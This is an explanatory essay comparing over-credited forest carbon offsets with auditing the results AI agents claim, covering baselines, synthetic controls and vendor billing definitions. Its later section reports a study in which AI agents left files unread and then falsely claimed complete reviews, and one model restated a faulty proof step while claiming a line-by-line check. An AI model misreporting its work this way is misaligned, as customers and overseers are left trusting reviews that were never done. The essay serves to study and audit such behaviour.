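# Auditing what AI agents achieve: lessons from carbon credits that overstated their results

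## How a carbon credit is calculated, and how an agent's result resembles it

A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Companies and governments buy credits to offset their own emissions. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025), a review of research on credit quality, puts the number issued so far at about 5.2 billion. Projects can earn credits by capturing gas from landfills, building wind farms, or keeping forests standing under schemes known as REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation). REDD+ is the largest project type in the voluntary market, where companies buy credits by choice rather than to meet a legal limit.

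Many of these credits overstate what the projects achieved, which is called over-crediting. One meta-analysis that Romm and colleagues cite covered nearly a billion tonnes of credits of several types and estimated that fewer than one in six reflected a real reduction.

AI agents raise a similar accounting problem. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by editing code or answering customers. If a company gives an agent a numerical target, and perhaps pays by the result, someone has to decide how much of the reported number the agent caused. Forest credits are a useful comparison because their calculation is explicit and researchers have spent two decades finding out where it goes wrong.

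### From a forest to a credit

A developer runs the carbon project, a verifier (an approved auditing firm) checks it, a registry sets the rules and issues the credits, and a buyer uses them. In most of what follows, the registry is Verra, whose Verified Carbon Standard is the largest voluntary scheme.

The developer first chooses a methodology, the rulebook for projects of that kind, and writes a project description. According to Verra's *Develop a VCS Project*, the public then has thirty days to comment, after which a verifier checks the plan against the rules and the developer applies to register the project.

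The plan has to define an area. Under Verra's current methodology, *Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and Forest Degradation* (2023), the land must have been forest for at least ten years before the project starts. The developer also may not draw the boundary to leave out places such as the woods next to a village. Otherwise, a developer could exclude the trees most likely to be cut down and then report low losses.

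The next step is to set the baseline, which is an estimate of the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the project. Here it is the forest loss expected if nobody intervened. Verra uses an *ex ante* estimate, meaning a forecast, rather than an *ex post* one, which would be based on what later happened in comparable forests. Developers used to set their own baselines, but under the 2023 rules, contractors working for Verra map the risk of deforestation across a whole region and assign each project a share of the expected loss. *VM0048 after two years* (April 2026), a commentary by Calyx Global, a firm that rates carbon credits, reported that 97 existing projects had to move to the new rules and that Verra had not yet issued any credits under them.

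Once the project is running, the developer monitors forest loss inside the project area and in a surrounding strip called the leakage belt. A verifier checks the monitoring report, Verra reviews it, and credits go into the developer's account. Verra's *VCS Program Details* describes each credit as one tonne reduced or removed, and as additional, durable and independently verified.

The buyer then retires the credit, taking it out of circulation, and counts it against its own emissions. Buyers retired nearly 250 million credits in 2024, about three quarters of them through voluntary markets, according to 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Carbon credit markets*. Counting a credit this way assumes that the world is at least as well off as if the buyer had cut its own emissions, as the Offset Guide, a reference site for buyers, explains. If the credit doesn't represent a real reduction or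 removal, nothing makes up for the tonne the buyer emitted.

### The formula, and what a baseline does to it

Stripped of detail, the calculation is:

credited result = (baseline loss − observed loss − leakage) × (1 − buffer share)

Leakage is harm that moves outside what the developer measures, as when a project turns loggers away and they cut trees in the next valley instead. Permanence means that the result lasts for the period claimed, and a reversal is a later loss, for example to fire. The registry holds back some of the credits, called the buffer, in case of a reversal.

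Suppose a project's baseline is 1,000 hectares of loss. The developer observes 600 hectares of loss and estimates leakage at 100, and the registry holds back 20 percent. The credited result is (1,000 − 600 − 100) × 0.8, or 240 hectares. The developer converts this to credits by multiplying it by the carbon each hectare would have released. At an illustrative 500 tonnes per hectare, 240 hectares yield 120,000 credits.

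Doubling the baseline to 2,000 hectares, with everything else unchanged, raises the result to (2,000 − 600 − 100) × 0.8, or 1,040 hectares. That is more than four times as much, even though the forest is the same in both cases.

This happens because the deductions for observed loss and leakage stay fixed while the baseline grows, so the whole increase is added to the credited part. With *B* for the baseline, *O* for observed loss and *L* for leakage, doubling *B* multiplies the credits by 1 + *B* / (*B* − *O* − *L*), which is above 2 whenever the project starts with a positive result and there is any observed loss or leakage. Smaller errors are magnified in the same way. A baseline 10 percent too high (1,100 hectares) yields 320 hectares of credit instead of 240, an excess of a third. The effect is largest when a project claims a small saving against a large expected loss.

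Holding leakage fixed exaggerates the baseline's effect a little. In Verra's *Estimation of Emission Reductions from Avoiding Unplanned Deforestation* (2024), the module with the full equations, part of the leakage is a proportion of the avoided loss, so a higher baseline increases the deduction. If leakage in the example is always a quarter of the avoided loss, doubling the baseline raises leakage from 100 hectares to 350 and the credited result to 840, still three and a half times the original. Verra also calculates the buffer before subtracting leakage, rather than afterwards as in the simple formula, which would give the original project 220 hectares instead of 240. The credited result remains sensitive to the baseline with either refinement.

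If the forest would have lost only 600 hectares without the project, the project saved none of the 240 hectares it was credited with, and the monitoring data would look the same. If an independent study instead estimated that the project saved 60 hectares, the over-crediting ratio (the credited result divided by the independent estimate) would be 4.

### An agent with a target

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) treat an agent as a configured system with four parts: the model, the harness (the software that manages its tools, memory and permissions), the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that delegates the work. Separating these parts matters for accounting because a better harness or an easier environment may improve the result even if the model is unchanged. Zhu and Cai call an agent's success verifiable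 only when evidence outside the model's own account can confirm it.

Typical targets might be support tickets resolved, bugs fixed, or a cut in a program's running time. Providers can also bill customers based on these numbers. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), a paper on contracts for AI services, reports that several prominent providers are promoting prices tied to outcomes, and that Amazon's 2026 guidance encourages linking payment to measurable business results. This is sensible because paying by the token, the unit of text a model processes, can reward an agent for being wordy. But paying by outcome requires measuring the outcome, and the paper warns that evaluation is noisy, costly, and often done by AI.

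The vendor, or the agent itself, is like the forest developer, because it does the work and reports the result. The customer is like the buyer. The grader, an automatic test or a model that marks each task as passed or failed, is like forest monitoring. A verifier checks the whole claim, including whether the grader can be trusted. The registry has no close counterpart, because in an ordinary contract the vendor and the customer decide between themselves what counts as a resolved ticket, and no outside body issues a certificate.

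The same calculation applies to an agent's result. Suppose a company expects 1,000 tickets a month to remain unresolved after a week without the agent, and 600 do with it. That is a reduction of 400, but another 100 customers gave up on the chat window and telephoned the call centre instead, so the company subtracts those and is left with 300. It then withholds 20 percent in case tickets reopen, which makes the agent's credited result 240 tickets.

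| Term in the formula | Forest project | Agent on a support desk | Can anyone observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline loss | Forest loss expected without the project | Tickets expected to stay unresolved without the agent | No, only estimate it |
| Observed loss | Forest loss during the project | Tickets still unresolved with the agent | Yes |
| Leakage | Clearing that moves to other forests | Work that moves to telephone staff or another team | In part |
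| Buffer share | Credits held back against fire or later clearing | Payment held back against reopened tickets | Later, as reversals occur |
| Credited result | Hectares saved, then tonnes | Tickets credited to the agent | No, it depends on the baseline |

When a target counts something good, such as bugs fixed, the order of subtraction is reversed. The credit is the number of bugs fixed with the agent, minus the number engineers would have fixed without it, minus any new bugs the fixes caused elsewhere.

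A result has additionality if it would not have occurred without the project or agent credited with it. Carbon specialists apply a stricter test. The Offset Guide defines a project as additional only if it would not have gone ahead without the expected revenue from credits. It rejects the looser comparison with "the absence of the project" because the owner might have carried out the same project without that revenue. A customer judging an agent usually needs only the looser test, which is whether the tickets would have been resolved without the agent. Whether the vendor would have supplied the agent at a lower price matters for negotiation, but not for measuring the result.

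### One side of the difference is missing

In both settings, the credited quantity is the difference between what happened and an unseen baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise. Cullenward (2022) writes in *Carbon Offsets & Net-Zero Climate Targets* that developers can measure and verifiers can check what happens with the project, but the baseline "cannot be directly observed".

More careful measurement improves only the part of the result that can be observed. For example, Verra makes developers scale up the forest loss they measure when its uncertainty exceeds 10 percent; at 20 percent uncertainty, the addition is about 5 percent. This is a reasonable allowance for sampling error, but it doesn't correct a forecast that wrongly assumed loggers would arrive. An agent's records have the same limit. If an agent reports closing a ticket that is still open, anyone with access to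 the ticket system can discover the false success. But the records don't show whether the customer would have solved the problem alone by the afternoon.

*Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) argues that calls, users and revenue are incomplete measures of what an agent contributes on a platform where companies combine agents. It recommends that the platform instead estimate how the agent changes the chance that a whole workflow succeeds. A heavily used agent may add very little if it duplicates what other software already did.

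Even with good data, the choice of comparison can change the measured effect. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) describes an airline's pilot of AI-driven pricing, which tested a pricing policy rather than an agent. To estimate what revenue in the pilot markets would have been without the new prices, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted average of control markets outside the pilot. Actual revenue was higher than this estimate, and it exceeded the unweighted average of the control markets by even more, so the unweighted average would have overstated the effect.

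Some software tasks can be run both with and without an agent's help, whereas a carbon project developer can't observe the same forest both protected and unprotected. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses this kind of comparison in training. In one arrangement, a model called the Thinker passes its output to another called the Solver. The method also runs the Solver alone on the same problem and credits the Thinker with the joint score minus the Solver's solo score. If the Solver would have succeeded anyway, the Thinker gets no credit.

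That advantage has limits. A customer whose ticket the agent has answered cannot go back to not having the answer. Even with running time, where an engineer can run the old program beside the new one and measure the difference exactly, the old program is the right baseline only if nobody else would have improved it. If a routine compiler upgrade due next month would have brought the same gain, the agent contributed only one month of faster running.

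### Claims that need no baseline, or an easy one

Some carbon projects largely avoid the problem. *Direct air capture* uses machines to pull carbon dioxide out of the air. *Global, robust and comparable digital carbon assets* (2024) notes that the baseline for this method is relatively simple, because hardly anyone would do it without being paid. The baseline is therefore close to zero. Landfill gas is also fairly easy to quantify, because the methane a project captures would, broadly, have escaped otherwise. But a landfill project can still fail on additionality, because California, as the Offset Guide points out, already requires landfill operators to capture the gas.

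Among agents' results, the clearest exception is a proof that a computer checks. If an agent writes a proof in a formal language and the checker accepts every step, the theorem holds as stated. A reader may still want to confirm that the formal statement matches what the author meant, but this does not require a forecast. Neither does a claim such as "this program returns the correct output on these thousand inputs", because it describes what exists, not a change from what would have existed. A claim that the proof saved a mathematician a year of work does need a baseline, because it depends on an estimate of how long the work would have taken without the proof.

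### How far others have made the comparison

Little published work connects carbon credits with auditing AI agents. The closest is *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which applies the idea of carbon leakage to a scheme of tradable computing permits and warns that AI companies might relocate to avoid paying for them. It deals with the computation AI uses, not the results agents claim. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) draws lessons for auditing AI from other industries, including nursing home inspections and safety checks on children's toys. It covers who should audit AI systems and what access they should have, but not how to calculate the credit an agent has earned.

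The case for applying lessons from forest carbon credits to AI agents rests on separate evidence about the credits and about AI systems. Nobody appears to have tested whether those lessons carry over, for example by applying crediting rules to a group of deployed agents and checking whether their reported results became more accurate.

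## How far forest credits were overstated, and why

Several years into a project, researchers can check the developer's forecast against what happened in similar forests that had no project. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combines six such evaluations, covering 44 REDD+ projects, or about 45 percent of those producing credits by 2020. By these estimates, 36 of the projects reduced deforestation, but together the 44 projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported.

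### Estimating a baseline after the event

An evaluator starts by looking for forest elsewhere that was in much the same position when the project began. One way of doing this is matching, which pairs small pieces of land. Swinfield and colleagues' own evaluation, one of the six, works roughly like this:

1. Sample 30-metre squares inside the project from a satellite map. For each one, record elevation, slope, travel time to the nearest healthcare facility (a stand-in for access to markets), and how much forest stood within a kilometre at the start of the project, five years earlier and ten years earlier.
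2. Collect candidate squares in the same country and type of ecosystem, at least 5 kilometres from any REDD+ project.
3. Pair each project square with the candidate closest to it on all these measures together. The land class, such as undisturbed or degraded forest, has to be identical at all three dates.
4. Check that the two groups are alike on average. For each measure, subtract one group's average from the other's and divide by the typical spread. If the answer is more than 0.25 in either direction, discard the set.
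5. Follow both groups forward from the start date. The loss in the matched squares is the *ex post* baseline, and subtracting the loss in the project squares gives the avoided deforestation.

The researchers repeat this with 100 random samples and average the results.

A synthetic control works with whole areas instead of small squares. West, Börner and colleagues used it on 12 projects in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (2020). They weighted rural properties outside the projects so that the blend had nearly the same history of deforestation as the project. They then kept the weights fixed and tracked deforestation in the blend after the project began.

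Suppose a project area lost 10, 12 and 14 hectares in the three years before the project. One nearby property lost 6, 8 and 10 hectares in those years, and another lost 14, 16 and 18, so their average, the synthetic control, matches the project area's losses each year. The next year the government cracks down on illegal clearing. The two properties lose 8 and 12 hectares, an average of 10, and the project area loses 7, so the project is credited with saving 3 hectares. A developer who had extended the old trend would have forecast a loss of 16 hectares and claimed 9, three times as much, because the claim would include the effect of the government's crackdown.

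Deforestation in Brazil fell sharply between 2004 and 2012. Eleven of the 12 developers had set their baselines from historical trends, and all 11 baselines were higher than the forest loss in the synthetic controls.

West and colleagues checked the method in two ways. First, they fitted the weights to the earlier part of the pre-project period and tested whether the blend tracked the later part, which it did reasonably well for 10 of the 12 projects. Second, they ran placebo tests, applying the same procedure to places that had no project. The true effect there is zero, so any gap between a placebo and its control is noise, and a real project counts as effective only if its gap is larger. Four projects had consistently less deforestation than their controls, but only one, Maísa, had a gap clearly larger than the noise. The researchers estimated that nearly 40 percent of Maísa's 50,000 credits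 still might not be additional.

### How large the overstatement was

Swinfield and colleagues averaged the available estimates for each project, up to five per project. They could calculate a confidence interval for the 42 of 44 projects that had more than one estimate. For 32 of those 42, the developer's claim was above the entire interval. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, had claimed too little. The evidence that the projects worked is weaker than the evidence that they over-claimed, because only 12 of the 42 showed a statistically significant reduction in deforestation.

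The figure of 10.7 is an aggregate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 26.5. The average over-crediting ratio per project was much lower, at 4.1 (2.7 to 7.0). An invented portfolio of four projects shows how both can be right:

| Project | Hectares claimed | Independent estimate | Over-crediting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| B | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| C | 1,000 | 125 | 8 |
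| D | 300 | −75 | None |
| Total | 1,500 | 150 | 10 |

The average of the three ratios is 4. It excludes Project D, which lost more forest than its control and so has no meaningful ratio. The aggregate divides total claims by total savings, which gives the largest project the most weight and includes D's negative result. Without D, the aggregate would fall to 5.3.

In the real data, most of the excess came from a few projects that issued very large numbers of credits. When Swinfield and colleagues removed the nine biggest issuers, the ratio for the rest was about 4.0. So the aggregate is the better guide for someone buying a random credit, and the average is better for someone picking a random project. The researchers take the average of 4.1 to mean that the typical project achieved about a quarter of what it claimed. That is a little harsh, because a few very high ratios can pull up an average.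 In the invented portfolio, the average is 4, but two of the three projects used to calculate it achieved half their claims.

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) used synthetic controls to evaluate 26 project sites in six countries. About 94 percent of the projects' credits did not represent real reductions, according to Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023).

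Tang and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to 52 projects, divided into 66 units. A summary by iDiv, the German biodiversity research centre where one of the authors works, reports that 21 units had significantly less deforestation than their controls and 11 had more. Evidence of avoided deforestation supported only 13.2 percent of tradable credits. Eos, a science magazine, reported that deforestation fell by up to 99 percent at one site in the Brazilian Amazon. Many Colombian projects, however, had baselines more than ten times the researchers' estimates.

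In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) estimated avoided deforestation using matching and further statistical adjustment. For the 23 projects with usable data on claims, developers reported about 123,000 hectares of avoided deforestation, while the researchers estimated about 32,000. Two projects accounted for roughly half the hectares claimed.

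The "fewer than one in six" figure in the previous section comes from a meta-analysis by Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*. They searched nearly 65,000 papers and kept only those that used experiments or rigorous observational comparisons, which left 14 studies of 2,346 crediting projects. They estimated that 25 percent of credits for avoided deforestation represented real emission reductions, compared with 11 percent for efficient cookstoves. They found no statistically significant reduction for wind power. Projects that destroyed HFC-23, an industrial waste gas, had the highest share, at 68 percent.

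| Study of forest projects | Main method | Share of claim supported | Equivalent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues, 2023 | Synthetic control | About 6% | About 17 |
| Swinfield and colleagues, aggregate | Six evaluations combined | About 9% | 10.7 |
| Tang and colleagues, from iDiv's summary | Synthetic control | 13.2% | 7.6 |
| Probst and colleagues, avoided deforestation only | Synthesis of studies | 25% | 4 |
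| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues | Matching | About 26% | 3.9 |

The five studies cover many of the same projects, and Thales West, who led two of the original evaluations, also co-wrote both syntheses, so the findings are not five independent confirmations. The ratios differ by a factor of four, partly because a few huge projects can dominate a total, but all five studies found that credits were greatly overstated.

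### Testing the objections

Swinfield and colleagues report that the controversy over these findings contributed to a fall of more than $1.1 billion in the value of the voluntary carbon market in 2023. Developers and Verra disputed the research on several grounds, and later studies tested some of their objections.

In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) objected to West's 2023 study on the grounds that global satellite maps miss forest loss. Permian Global, a company that develops forest projects, argued in its *Response to West et al. (2023)* that developers calibrate their own maps better to local conditions. The objection has some merit, because a map that shows only a fifth of the clearing everywhere also shows only a fifth of the difference between a project and its control. An undercount that severe would explain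 the average ratio of 4.1. To explain the aggregate ratio of 10.7, the maps would have to miss about nine tenths of all clearing.

Swinfield and colleagues compared a global European Union map of tropical moist forest, which several of the evaluations used, with the developers' own maps inside 36 project areas. The global map showed a median loss of 0.26 percent a year, more than the 0.17 percent on the developers' maps. With a different definition, which included degraded forest and counted only long-term clearing, the two did not differ significantly.

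That test has two gaps. Developers rarely publish loss rates for the areas they used to set their baselines, so the researchers couldn't compare the maps there. And Permian Global complained about a different dataset, Global Forest Change, which West and Tang used. But Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues used the European map and still found that developers had claimed 3.9 times too much, so the choice of dataset can't be the whole explanation. Calyx Global's *The REDD controversy* makes a similar point with a single project, where the map showed a historical loss of 7 hectares a year. If the map undercounted fivefold, as critics had suggested, the loss was 35 hectares a year, still far below the developer's 2020 baseline of 547 hectares.

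Verra objected that the studies gave inconsistent results because they used different methods. Their estimates of how much individual projects saved do differ, which is why so few of the reductions in the combined data are statistically significant. But the results are much more consistent on whether the claims were too high, since for most projects the claim is above the whole range of estimates.

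Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) also criticized the sample, noting that West and colleagues had examined 26 of the 93 REDD projects listed on the registry and left two of those out of the analysis. Later studies covered more projects, but none took a random sample. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, for example, began with 71 mapped projects and had to drop 35 that were too new, had too little undisturbed forest, or had no good matches. Their results may not hold for the projects they dropped.

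Permian Global also argued that nobody had shown synthetic controls to be more accurate than the developers' methods. It is fair to ask for such evidence, and Rau, Holland and colleagues (2025) tried to provide it for matching in *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits*. They chose 27 placebo areas that resembled real project sites but had no REDD+ activity, and set an imaginary start date of 2011. Because there was no project, the forest loss they observed over the next ten years was the counterfactual, and they could compare each method's estimate with it.

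*Ex post* matching achieved a fit of 85 percent, where 100 would mean perfect prediction. The three forecasting methods tested achieved between 13 and 51 percent, and their forecasts were too low on average. This suggests that forecasting is unreliable but doesn't inflate baselines by itself, so the upward bias in real projects must have had another cause.

The matching method was also biased in the projects' favour. It overestimated loss in the placebo areas by about 0.3 percentage points a year, so it would have credited imaginary projects with saving forest. That is slightly more than the average reduction that Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues found in real projects, 0.26 points. The two numbers come from different places and somewhat different methods, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. Still, the bias casts more doubt on the finding that most projects reduced deforestation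 than on the finding that they over-claimed, because if matching overstates what projects achieved, the true over-crediting is worse.

Some of the researchers behind both Swinfield's and Rau's papers may have a conflict of interest, because they help run Canopy PACT, a charity that supports new crediting methods for forests. Tang and colleagues, most of whom work at a laboratory in Guangdong, reached a similar conclusion about over-crediting.

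The hardest objection to answer is that a project forest and its matched forest may differ in ways that don't appear on any map. Suppose a dispute over who owns the land meant loggers were about to reach a forest, and developers chose it because of that threat. The matched forest would then be safer than the project forest, and the evaluation would understate what the project saved.

Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues answered with an approach from the 1950s debate over smoking. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that a genetic predisposition to both smoking and lung cancer might explain why smokers developed the disease more often. Cornfield and colleagues calculated that, because smokers had nine times the risk of nonsmokers, the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers to explain the difference.

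Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues added a hypothetical hidden factor to their estimates and compared its strength with that of accessibility (travel time to the nearest town), the strongest influence they could observe. Without the hidden factor, 5 of the 23 projects had saved at least as much as they claimed. That number rose to 10 with a factor as strong as accessibility, 15 with one twice as strong, and 17 with one three times as strong, which still left six claims too high.

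The researchers say that nobody has identified a hidden factor of that size, and that it would have to favour the projects in case after case to explain the gap for the whole group. This argument is persuasive for the group but less so for a single project, because a factor twice as strong as accessibility would explain the gap for most projects individually. The test also can't detect every kind of error. Swinfield and colleagues acknowledge that travel time to healthcare is a rough proxy for the value of land, and that they used travel times from 2019, after most of the projects had begun and perhaps changed the local roads. Projects may also push clearing into the forests used as controls, but that would make the projects look better than they were, so it can't explain the gap.

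### Tracing the error, one input at a time

To find the source of the excess, Swinfield and colleagues started with their own calculation for the 17 projects with complete data. They replaced their inputs with the developers' versions one at a time, recalculating after each change, until they reached the developers' calculation.

The researchers first estimated that the median share of forest saved each year was 0.18 percent. The developers' figure was 0.95 percent, which left a gap of 0.77 percentage points to explain.

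| Input replaced with the developers' version | Avoided loss (% a year) | Change | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | | |
| Loss measured inside the project | 0.20 | +0.02 | About 2% |
| Area used for comparison | 0.64 | +0.44 | 57% |
| Map used for that area (inferred) | 0.35 | −0.29 | −37% |
| Forecasting model | 0.95 | +0.60 | 78% |

Each share is the change divided by 0.77, apart from rounding. The shares add up to 100 percent because the negative step offsets part of the others.

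Forest credits were overstated mainly because developers misjudged what would have happened to the forest without their projects. Measurement errors inside the projects contributed little, since developers reported roughly the right amount of surviving forest. Most of them had probably protected some of it.

Under the older rules, a developer estimated past deforestation in a reference area that was supposed to resemble the project but often didn't. One Peruvian project had a reference area right outside its boundary, but points there were on average 13.8 hours' travel from the nearest healthcare facility, compared with 25.5 hours inside the project. The reference area was also 78 percent forested at the start of its evaluation period, while the project was 95 percent forested. Across the 17 projects, reference areas were easier to reach and had less forest, both signs of greater pressure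 to clear. The matched forests did not differ meaningfully from the projects on any of these measures.

The developer then used a model to forecast loss in the project area from past loss in the reference area. The model might be a simple average or a curve fitted to the trend, and developers had some freedom to choose among approved methods. Swinfield and colleagues didn't test these models directly. The 78 percent is what remained after they accounted for the other steps, and it depends heavily on the step with the negative figure.

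That negative step is an inference. Inside the projects, the developers' maps typically showed 0.58 times as much loss as the European map. The researchers had no figures from the developers for the reference areas, so they assumed the same ratio applied there and scaled the loss down accordingly. Without that assumption, avoided loss stays at 0.64 percent before the last step, and the model explains only 0.31 of the 0.77, or about 40 percent. Modelling therefore probably caused between two fifths and four fifths of the excess.

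The 57 percent for the reference area is also uncertain. According to the paper's methods, the researchers measured loss in the reference areas over the years before each project, but in the matched forests during the project, so some of the difference may come from the period rather than the place. The figure also depends on the order of the steps. If the researchers had scaled for the maps first, the effect of changing the area would have been roughly two fifths smaller. With only 17 projects, most individual steps were not statistically significant, although the overall gap was.

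An auditor can use the same procedure on any inflated figure that comes from a formula. For example, a vendor might say its AI agent cut a support desk's unresolved tickets by 400, while an auditor estimates 100. The auditor counts 620 unresolved tickets with the agent and 720 in a similar team without it. The vendor counts 600 with the agent and compares that with a baseline of 1,000, which it got by taking 900 unresolved tickets from a busier team and adding 100 for expected growth.

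The auditor starts from a result of 100 tickets and first uses the vendor's count of 600, which raises the result to 120. Switching to the busier team raises it to 300, and adding the forecast growth raises it to 400. Of the 300 excess tickets, 20 (7 percent) come from the count, 180 (60 percent) from the choice of team and 100 (33 percent) from the forecast. Rechecking every ticket would have corrected only the 20 that came from the count.

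The order of the steps doesn't matter here because each one adds or subtracts a fixed number. It would matter if the vendor had added a percentage for growth, because that would add more tickets for the busier team than for the similar one. In that case, the auditor should run the steps in more than one order and give a range for each cause.

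## Check that the reported result happened

Errors in measuring the project forests explained only about 2 percent of the gap between the developers' claims and Swinfield and colleagues' estimates. Satellites record forest clearing independently of the developer, so a false report of standing trees would be easy to expose. An agent's customer often has less independent evidence, because the agent writes the only account of its work that most customers read. An auditor of agents therefore has to confirm that the reported result happened before estimating the baseline.

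The audit begins before the work does. The customer writes down what counts as one success and what evidence would show it, and the auditor later examines that evidence instead of the agent's report. Suppose a shop wants an agent to refund customers whose parcels never arrived. "Refunds handled" is too vague to audit. A usable definition would be a refund of the right amount that appears in the payment system within two days, after the agent has confirmed with the courier that the parcel is missing, and within the shop's refund policy. Four questions then need separate answers:

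| Question | Where to look | How a refund could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent do the work? | The record of its actions | It reports checking with the courier but never did |
| Did the end state change? | The payment system | It announces a refund that it never issued |
| Did it use permitted means? | The record of its actions, beside the policy | It splits a large refund in two to get under a limit |
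| Would the person who asked accept the result? | The shop's own review | The money arrives with a message the shop would never send |

A single piece of evidence rarely answers all four questions. For instance, the payment system can show that the money arrived, but not whether the agent contacted the courier.

### What vendors bill as a resolution

Companies that charge per outcome already have to define success, and their definitions differ most over how to treat customers who stop replying. Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution for its support agent, Fin, and its *Fin pricing* defines two kinds of resolution. A resolution is "confirmed" when the customer indicates that the answer was satisfactory, and a reply such as "Ok thanks" is enough. It is "assumed" when the customer leaves without asking for more help. Intercom charges for both, but in *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation*, a marketing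 page for Fin, it writes that it counts only cases where the issue was "confirmed solved", which seems inconsistent with charging for assumed resolutions.

Zendesk, a rival, requires more than silence. According to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, a messaging conversation counts as resolved after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI evaluation has found the agent's answer relevant and the last interaction is of an approved type, such as positive feedback. A conversation counts as unresolved if the user starts a live chat, asks for a callback or gives negative feedback. However, a relevant answer can still leave the problem unsolved. Zendesk criticizes other platforms for counting a conversation as resolved when a customer asks about a refund, learns that refunds take five to seven business days, and leaves, but an AI evaluator might well find that answer relevant.

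In a comment under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, a customer reported checking 100 real tickets and finding that the agent had not resolved about 30 percent of them. This is one unverified complaint about earlier rules, so it is weak evidence of Zendesk's error rate today, but any buyer could do the same check.

Other definitions are stricter or looser. Sierra, another vendor, charges for outcomes that the customer explicitly agrees to, according to *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?* on the blog of My AskAI, a competitor. Intercom has loosened its definition. It now bills for "outcomes", which include handing a conversation to a person if the buyer has set up the agent to do that, according to its *Understanding Fin outcomes*. A business may be glad to pay for a good handoff, but it can no longer treat the number of outcomes as the number of problems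 solved.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations in a month. In 300 the customer confirms that the agent helped, in 500 the customer leaves silently, and in 200 the customer asks for a person. A contract that counts silence as success credits the agent with 800 resolutions, and the buyer pays $792 at $0.99 each. If 30 percent of the silent customers still had their problem, the agent solved only 650, so the over-crediting ratio is 1.23 and each solved problem cost $1.22. A contract that counts only explicit confirmation would credit 300 and miss more than half of the agent's successes. The buyer can get a more accurate count by contacting a random sample of the silent customers, or by checking whether they wrote or called again within a week.

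### Did the agent do the work?

A company that asks an agent to review a set of files is paying in large part for assurance that the agent read them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how reliable that assurance is with a set of tasks named OverclaimBench. They gave 12 models five review jobs, such as auditing the code of a billing service or vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and ran each job 20 times per model. One model refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs. Each job's files fit within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so no agent had to skip files for lack of room.

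The researchers measured reading from transcripts, which record each action an agent takes and everything its tools return:

1. Before the runs, they identified the lines in each file that appeared in no other file.
2. They collected all the text that tools returned to the agent, or to any subagent (a helper agent to which it had delegated part of the job).
3. They counted a file as read if at least one of its unique lines appeared in that text. Seeing the file's name was not enough.
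4. They gave the list of unread files and the agent's final report to a separate model, which judged whether the report claimed a complete review, admitted the gap or left it out.

This standard is generous because seeing one line of a file counts as reading all of it. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of runs. Of those 774 incomplete runs, 80.4 percent ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. The rate ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

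Each job also contained between one and four defects that the researchers had planted, so they could see what the unread files cost the customer:

| Type of run | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and the agent claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, and the agent left out the gap | 213 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, and the agent admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

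Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read every file. Some of that difference may reflect the difficulty of the jobs, because the figures pool easy and hard ones. But reading did matter, since agents reported 83.2 percent of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and only 1.8 percent when they had not. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most defects, but the admission was still more useful to the customer than a false claim, because the customer would know to have someone finish the review.

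Smyth and colleagues also ran 1,200 further trials in which they either required or prohibited subagents. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9 to 69.6 percent. But when a review was incomplete, agents with subagents were less likely to admit it, and the share of these reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent. Misleading reports still fell from about 46 percent of all runs to about 30 percent, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

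These rates don't describe agents' work in general, because they come from only five jobs. The researchers made the jobs demanding on purpose, since simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results look worse. An agent can have a good reason to search selectively instead of reading everything, so failing to mention an unread file is sometimes a minor fault. Explicit false claims, which appeared in 53 percent of incomplete runs, are harder to excuse.

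A transcript can prove that an agent never opened a file, but it can't prove that the agent checked the files it did open. In a follow-up test, the researchers gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model restated the step correctly without noting the change, then reported that it had checked the argument line by line. An auditor can test whether a review was careful by planting a few known defects, as the researchers did, and counting how many the agent finds.

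### Did the end state change?

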